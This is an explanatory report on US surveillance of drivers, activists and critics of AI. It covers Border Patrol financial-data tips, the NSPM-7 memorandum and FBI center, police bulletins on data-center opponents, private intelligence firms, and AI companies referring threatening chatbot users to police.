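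One night in May, Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol stopped Kyle Olson on Interstate 90 and told him that his license plate was partly obstructed. Olson later received a Homeland Security document through discovery in his criminal case. In it, Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team, wrote that he had seen financial activity "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, Phelps had also reviewed Olson's criminal history before he passed the information to Beck.

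Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. They also found marijuana products in his car. Olson said he worked at a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking them home to Wisconsin, and prosecutors later charged him with possession with intent to distribute. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* claims that 404 Media found no instance of the program identifying people who may have committed crimes. Olson's case is a counterexample, since the tip was about drugs and his car contained them. But his case came to light because he was prosecuted, and drivers whom police search and release never receive a document like his, so one correct tip can't show how often the teams are right.

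CBP told 404 Media that it uses "intelligence-informed analysis", follows the law and respects privacy. It declined to say which financial records the teams examine or whether they get warrants for them. The 1976 Supreme Court decision that helped create the third-party doctrine was about bank records, so the Fourth Amendment may offer little protection. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that generally requires federal agencies to use formal legal process to get a customer's records from a bank, with exceptions that include banks reporting suspicious activity on their own initiative. The privacy group EPIC argued in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* (October 2026) that the agency's silence raises concerns about violations of privacy rights and statutes, and asked lawmakers to restrict predictive policing.

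Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told 404 Media that probable cause "cannot be synthetically generated". He also accused the agency of parallel construction, the practice of creating a second explanation for an investigation to hide how it really began. Police have good reasons to protect some sources, such as an informant whose life would be at risk. But a judge can review an informant's reliability in private, while neither a judge nor a defendant can question an algorithm they don't know about.

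The published cases concern suspected smuggling, and none involves a driver stopped for going to a protest. The method could easily be used on people traveling to protests, because the Border Patrol decides which travel is suspicious and keeps its criteria secret. The agency has already searched Flock's network for a vehicle under the label "Portland Riots".

Congress has done little so far. Tau and Burke (2025) reported in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* that Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats questioned in November 2025 whether the program was legal. Markey wrote to CBP that the agency feeds its camera data into an algorithm and then has drivers stopped on pretexts. Meanwhile, CBP was due to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance systems, including AI for the plate reader program.

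### What NSPM-7 orders

The Border Patrol's criteria concern travel and money, while NSPM-7 brings political views into a federal effort to prevent violence. President Trump signed it on September 25, 2025, fifteen days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

Trump gave his reasons in the White House memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). Besides Kirk's killing, he cited the 2024 murder of a health insurance executive, the 2022 attempt to kill Justice Brett Kavanaugh, two attempts on his own life and a shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas the day before the memorandum. Most of these attacks targeted conservatives or federal officers. He left out the killing of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic leader in Minnesota's legislature, and her husband three months earlier. He also claimed that attacks on ICE officers had risen by more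 than 1,000 percent, without giving the underlying numbers.

The violence is real, and preventing more of it is a normal duty of government. Trump's claim about its cause is more disputable. He wrote that the violence "does not emerge organically" and results from organized campaigns, united by what their members call anti-fascism. The "common threads" he listed behind it include anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, support for overthrowing the government, "extremism on migration, race, and gender", and hostility toward people with traditional American views on family, religion and morality.

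The orders themselves are mostly about crimes. They put the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine federal agents with state and local police, in charge of a national strategy. The task forces must investigate federal crimes connected with recruiting or "radicalizing" people for political violence. They must also investigate the funders and employees of organizations that aid the main offenders. The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on when to report suspicious activity. The IRS must make sure tax-exempt groups are not financing political violence.

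One instruction that comes close to prediction requires the attorney general to identify behaviors, "recurrent motivations" and other signs common to the groups that organize such acts, so that investigators can find and prevent "potential violent activity". The same guidance must treat several politically motivated acts as domestic terrorism priorities, including assault, rioting and trespass. Protesters who hold a sit-in often commit trespass, which falls far short of the federal definition of domestic terrorism because that definition requires an act dangerous to human life.

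### Does it allow investigations of beliefs?

The administration can point to several limits. The listed views appear as a description of what motivates violence, and the orders refer to federal crimes. Agencies must carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law", and the FBI's guidelines forbid opening an inquiry solely because of First Amendment activity. The White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025), describes the targets as people engaged in political violence and intimidation.

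Critics reply that the effect will be broader than the wording suggests. The ACLU of Maine argued in *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) that the president was adding nonprofits, their donors and activists to a list of internal enemies. As with the Biden administration's rule on AI and protest, the word "solely" in the FBI's guidelines leaves a gap, because an agent can still treat anti-capitalism as one factor among several.

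Political views are poor evidence that someone will become violent. Even if every political killer were hostile to capitalism, using the list to find suspects would mean starting with millions of Americans, almost none of whom will hurt anyone. A specific threat, an attempt to buy a weapon or visits to a target's home would narrow the search much faster.

The FBI's own assessment also does not fit well with Trump's account of organized campaigns. In its budget request, the FBI wrote that lone offenders are difficult to detect because they can radicalize on their own and get guns. Investigating an organization's donors does little to identify offenders who don't belong to one.

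After Kirk's killing, for example, FBI Director Kash Patel first said the bureau was looking into possible accomplices and promised to investigate everyone in the Discord chats the accused man had used. According to Klippenstein's *FBI's New Political Pre-Crime Center* (April 2026), Patel later concluded there was no evidence of outside involvement. Klippenstein obtained screenshots of the chats and interviewed participants, and he reported that the participants had talked about games, not politics.

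NSPM-7 gives people no rights they can enforce in court. Courts may still review it, because the government used it as the basis for the investigation that led to charges against 15 Minnesota activists in June 2026, and Common Cause has challenged it in its lawsuit over the treatment of observers.

Trump addressed the memorandum to the secretaries of state, the treasury and homeland security and to the attorney general, but not to the Pentagon. The memorandum gives the military no task, though the military could become involved because the task forces may ask other agencies to use their existing powers in support.

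### The FBI's new center

Klippenstein reported on a new office, the NSPM-7 Joint Mission Center, which he found in the FBI's 2027 budget request. He called the office a "pre-crime center" and wrote that it was "proactively" identifying domestic terrorists motivated by any of the views on Trump's list.

The budget document confirms much of this. The FBI wrote that it oversees the center, which has staff from ten agencies and combines intelligence, operational support and financial analysis. The same paragraph repeats Trump's list of views almost word for word, but presents them as views to which violent conduct "commonly" relates. A separate sentence describes the center's task as working to "proactively identify networks and prosecute domestic terrorist and related criminal actors". Klippenstein joined the two passages, and "pre-crime" is his term, not the FBI's. His reading is reasonable,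 since an office created under NSPM-7 would presumably use the list in NSPM-7, but the document does not make the views criteria for choosing whom to investigate.

The FBI does not mention AI in its paragraph on the center, but it does in its summary of the counterterrorism budget. There it asked for an extra $166 million for four things, including continued work on NSPM-7 and "AI-powered" tools for responding to the effects of global terrorism. Although the two items share a budget line, the tools are not necessarily for the center. Elsewhere in the request, the FBI asked for money to make its computer network ready for AI and to automate security checks on its own systems. It also described existing tools for social media analysis and "big-data exploitation" without linking them to NSPM-7.

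Klippenstein called the request the largest increase in counterterrorism spending in years. It would raise the program's budget by about 15 percent, but $60 million of the increase is for security at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. The other $106 million would cover the AI tools, the center's work and shared intelligence platforms, but the public document does not give a separate amount for each.

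According to the request, War Department analysts also support a different FBI effort, the Homeland Security Task Forces, which pursue cartels and foreign gangs. The FBI distinguishes these from the terrorism task forces that NSPM-7 put in charge. The request does not name the ten agencies at the new center, so it is not public whether the military is one of them. The FBI referred Congress to a classified addendum for further details of the counterterrorism request.

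## Monitoring of people who oppose AI

Police, federal agencies, private intelligence firms and AI companies have begun to monitor people who oppose AI and the data centers that run it. The evidence is uneven. For the government, it consists of one leaked police bulletin and press accounts of a much larger leak. For private intelligence firms, it is mostly sales material, and for AI companies, it is mostly police reports and remarks by their own security staff. These accounts describe monitoring by civilian agencies and companies, not by the military. Most of the monitoring relies on public posts and news stories, and only some of it clearly involves AI.

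### Attacks on AI companies

Those who monitor AI's opponents can point to real attacks. On April 10, 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then went to the company's headquarters. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama there with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene. He had told security staff that he came "to burn it down and kill anyone inside", according to the complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Fortune (2026) reported that he was also carrying a document that set out his beliefs about AI and named other executives.

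Two days later, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car, though it is unclear whether they were aiming at him. On April 15, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by The Currency. One executive-protection company said demand from technology firms had clearly risen, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*.

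The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the Army's academy, argues that the April attacks fit an older pattern, in which some people turn to violence against a technology's makers when they think the technology does concentrated harm and official channels are closed to them. If so, police who treat lawful protest as a warning sign could make violence more likely, because protest is one of the channels people still have.

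### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote a warning about data centers in December 2025 and shared it with other police agencies through the national fusion center network. The Intercept obtained the warning and published it on June 1, 2026, in Sledge and Biddle (2026), *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

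The center's analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists", a broad term that the FBI also uses, were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers with physical or cyber attacks. They had "medium confidence" in this and acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers near Philadelphia. Their sources were news articles, a journal article and Homeland Security reports based on public information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026). The listed sources did not include an AI monitoring product.

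Some of the posts the analysts collected were alarming, with users of a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites talking about burning down data centers or visiting them with explosives. Others were much less alarming, such as a Facebook meme and a reference to the fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The published accounts do not identify any of the users.

The analysts treated protest as part of the threat, naming three planned data centers as possible sites of future protests and, according to Sledge and Biddle, listing "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from extremists. Police have ordinary reasons to know about a protest in advance, such as closing a street, but an officer who reads about one in a warning about extremists may take it as a step toward violence. The analysts offered no evidence that the local opponents were moving toward violence.

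Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, would not discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring continued. He told the Inquirer that such assessments are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, called the bulletin an effort "to demonize community opposition" to data centers.

The Inquirer could not independently verify the document, though Gripp did not dispute that it was genuine. The document shows that analysts gathered critics' posts for at least one report, which is less than the continuous tracking that the Intercept's headline suggests. In a similar case in 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling.

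### "Anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 Wired reported on more than 1,000 pages of leaked, unpublished reports from across the country by the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*. The agencies had begun to describe "anti-tech extremism" as a category of domestic threat. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reported that New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote one of the assessments. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* describes what appears to be the same assessment, which warned that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centers.

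Intelligence reports like these do not authorize anything by themselves. "Anti-tech extremism" is not a crime, and the FBI's usual limits on opening an inquiry still apply. But analysts can use the label as a heading for collecting and sharing reports, and agents can cite it as a purpose when opening an inquiry. NSPM-7, the presidential memorandum on political violence, does not list opposition to technology among the views it associates with violence, but it does list anti-capitalism, which the Philadelphia analysts also noted.

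Accounts differ on how the agencies treat peaceful opponents. Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who writes for The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, says the FBI and Homeland Security are using the category to target protected speech and assembly, whether or not anyone has committed or intends a crime. Tom's Hardware reports that critics fear peaceful opposition could come to be surveilled and criminalized. Describing a lawful protest in a threat report is a kind of monitoring, but investigating the participants goes much further. The public would need case files to know how often agents do that.

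Boguslaw knows the material well. In Hedges (2026), *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, he discussed what he found in unpublished reports from the same agencies. He also wrote the main accounts of the private firms and of Anthropic's security team, so much of the public record depends on one openly critical journalist. His quotations are specific and useful, but he often claims more than the quoted words show.

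### Opponents as foreign agents

President Trump and some Republicans in Congress say China encourages or pays for opposition to data centers. In June 2026, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the White House and the FBI's director for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block data centers. Days later, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, who he said was behind a network of nonprofits that attack American AI projects.

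*Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republicans lead 55 percent of the opposition to data centers, so a foreign influence campaign would not explain most of it. Foreign governments do run such campaigns, and investigating one is a legitimate job for the FBI.

On September 14 Trump wrote on Truth Social that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. Two days after he began posting on the subject, the Justice Department warned that people who further the "goals" of a foreign power in public activities, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein concludes in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (2026) that the warning was aimed at opponents of AI. The timing supports this, but the department did not identify any protest.

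The foreign-agent laws cover people who act at a foreign power's request or under its direction or control. A farmer who opposes a data center because of its water use is not a foreign agent, even if the Chinese government welcomes that opposition. The accusation still matters, because a suspected foreign link lets agencies use intelligence powers they could not use against a purely domestic campaign. Boguslaw also reports, from documents that Klippenstein obtained, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told State Department staff they were monitoring an alliance of "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements".

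### Firms that sell reports on AI's critics

In August 2026 Boguslaw described what three private intelligence firms offer to clients worried about opposition to AI. In March 2025 RANE Network, which bought the geopolitical intelligence company Stratfor in 2020, emailed an offer to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agency that regulates interstate electricity and gas. RANE proposed a tailored assessment of rising "anti-technology sector sentiment among both the public and governments", covering the role of misinformation and conspiracy theories, risks to supply chains and how technology companies could respond. Boguslaw does not report that the commission bought the assessment.

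In a May 2026 webinar, RANE's analysts listed protests by artists worried about copyright, environmental groups, labor unions and laid-off workers, along with people concerned about civil liberties and mental health. They discussed following "online chatter", and one analyst said that some anti-tech and environmental protest groups had gone on to "violent extremism". Some people in past movements did, but that is a poor reason to monitor unions and artists. RANE did not respond to Boguslaw's requests for comment. Stratfor, which RANE bought, had monitored critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola, according to emails that hackers stole in 2011.

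In June, Kroll, a large corporate investigation firm, advertised to data center operators "risk intelligence" on activism, labor tensions, public controversy and events that could damage a company's reputation. On July 31, Liferaft, an online monitoring company owned by the security firm Securitas, published an analysis of thousands of social media and forum posts that expressed anger at AI executives or opposed new data centers. The company warned of a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric", which it said matched how movements organize.

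That sentence would describe the start of any campaign, including a petition drive. A company that wants to prevent arson would learn more from the few posts that mention a target, a date or a weapon. Companies may want the broader reports because a permit denied after a well-attended hearing can cost a data center operator far more than vandalism.

Boguslaw calls the products "dossiers about critics", but the passages he quotes describe groups and trends and do not profile a named person. He does not say how much of the sorting the firms do with AI. Liferaft scans thousands of posts for a particular grievance, a kind of task that language models have made cheaper.

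### What Anthropic's security team does

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system to keep tabs on activists" who oppose rapid AI development. He called its approach "pre-crime", a term Anthropic's staff do not use in the passages he quotes. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

The clearest evidence that Anthropic follows protests is a 2025 podcast interview with Keon Ellison, who manages the company's security operations center. He described an executive's visit to a major city the year before. Anthropic gets alerts from Samdesk, a service that detects risks and breaking events, much as Dataminr does for police. Samdesk first warned of a planned protest, then reported that the organizers had moved it forward because of a permit problem. With about an hour's notice, the security team changed the executive's route and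 used a service entrance at the hotel. In the quoted passages, Ellison does not say what the protest was about, so it may have had nothing to do with AI. He also does not describe collecting anything about the people who attended.

In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to investigate threats that include "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and spying by foreign states. The specialist would use public sources to research "specific threats, actors, and events". Security departments often list activism because a blockade can close an office. Still, Anthropic listed a lawful activity alongside terrorism, and nothing in the quoted text rules out compiling a file on someone who organizes peaceful pickets. The posting only advertises a job, so it is not evidence that anyone has done this.

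Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The Journal reported that the company was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it later took to police, which suggests that the process finds people worth worrying about. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people who did nothing it has also tracked, how long it keeps their files, or whether a hostile blog post is enough to open one.

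An Anthropic security manager said in the podcast that the goal was to move from reacting to "predictive and preventative threat engagement". Boguslaw treats this as pre-crime policing. The phrase also describes ordinary threat assessment, in which a security team notices that someone has sent menacing letters and checks whether that person has bought a weapon or come to the building. Starting with a person's conduct avoids many of the false alarms that come from scanning a whole population.

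The published evidence does not establish that Anthropic has a system aimed at dissenters, and ordinary protection against real threats better explains most of what the company does, including the hotel episode. Critics are still right to complain about missing limits, because Anthropic has published no rule that separates criticism from a threat. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* went further than Boguslaw by linking the "pre-crime" approach to the advertised job. Both outlets either contrasted the monitoring with Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or linked to coverage of that refusal. A company guarding its executives has far less power over people than a government does, but it can use the same public information about lawful activity.

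OpenAI has sought information about its critics more openly. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for private messages about a California AI bill. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether Musk was funding the groups. A subpoena can be more intrusive than reading public posts, but the recipient knows about it and can ask a judge to limit it.

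### Threats typed into a chatbot

AI companies can also see what people write to their chatbots, which most security departments cannot. In August 2026 The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had told police about a man who wrote to Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told the newspaper that he was joking. Anthropic told police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but, citing internal policy, refused to give them the messages. Police did not arrest him.

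Police normally want to hear about signs as specific as a claim to have bought a rifle and chosen a target, so reporting him is easy to defend. Withholding the messages is harder to defend, because their tone and context could have helped officers tell a joke from a plan. Without them, officers had to rely on a summary from the company that felt threatened.

In a later referral in Florida, Anthropic's human reviewers reported a conversation in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). In October, Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) reported that she faced a second-degree felony charge. In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) described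 a man in South Korea who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat. Anthropic gave the FBI his messages and data, and the police who visited him found nothing dangerous.

Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) by Focal News, a small local outlet that cites records. Five of the reports concerned Claude conversations, and Anthropic handed over users' identifying information even when its own security staff doubted the threat. All the known cases involve talk of violence, and none involves someone reported merely for opposing AI. The Florida case had nothing to do with AI companies.

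OpenAI's best-known case shows the danger of not reporting a user to police. In 2025 its staff debated whether to report Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user, and its leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the company banned the account and took no further action. Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Local police already knew of other worrying behavior, so it is unclear whether a report would have changed the outcome. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had revised its criteria and would now report such an account.

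Google's public policy on government requests allows it to give an agency information when it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. This is looser than OpenAI's old test, which required the harm to be imminent. Anthropic is vaguer still, writing in its September 2026 threat report that it had shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that the company has published no threshold for going to the police.

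In comments to the Standard that Common Dreams quoted, Eric Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, partly sympathized with Anthropic because a company that stays silent can face serious liability if a crime follows. But he also expects over-reporting, saying that as AI companies "become more hated", they will feel pressure to report people whom police should not be targeting. A needless report has few consequences for the company but can lead to a police visit for the user. If companies published their threshold for reporting users, along with yearly counts of referrals and their outcomes, outsiders could see whether they report too often or too rarely.

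### What the law requires

Few laws stop a private company from reading and analyzing public posts. California's consumer privacy law, one of the country's strictest, excludes most publicly available information. Labor law is stricter. It generally bars employers from spying on their own workers' union activity, so it applies to some of what Kroll and RANE discuss. Otherwise, people usually have no right to know that a security firm has a file on them.

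Private messages have more protection. A 1986 law restricts what phone and internet companies may volunteer to the government, with exceptions for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury and for protecting the company's own rights or property. Courts have not settled whether the law covers chatbots. If it does, the exceptions would probably allow a company to report a credible threat against its staff. A report the company does not believe would be harder to justify as an emergency.

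When a company searches on its own initiative, the Fourth Amendment starts to matter once police receive the material. Officers generally don't need a warrant to look at whatever the company's employees have already viewed, but they need one to go further, for example to read the rest of the user's account. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Police would therefore be on firmer legal ground reading a chat that a human reviewer has read than one that only a classifier has flagged. If officers ask a company to run a search, the company can become the government's agent, and the amendment then covers its search too.

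A company's person-of-interest file could fail the reasonable-suspicion test for federally funded police databases. A 2023 Supreme Court decision requires prosecutors in threat cases to show that the defendant at least recklessly disregarded how threatening the words would seem. That may be difficult when the defendant used a chatbot as a diary and did not expect anyone to read the messages.

Designating AI as critical infrastructure could make these exchanges routine. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had favored the stricter Senate limits on military AI, called for the government to give AI this status, which dams and hospitals already have, arguing that nearly every other critical sector now depends on AI. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that the label would help AI companies and federal agencies exchange information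 about U.S. citizens, and cites unnamed sources who expect it to be used mainly to monitor critics. The attacks of April 2026 are a fair argument for sharing warnings about arson and shootings. But under a 2002 law, much of the security information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give Homeland Security is exempt from public records requests, so the public could find it harder to learn whether the warnings also covered protests.
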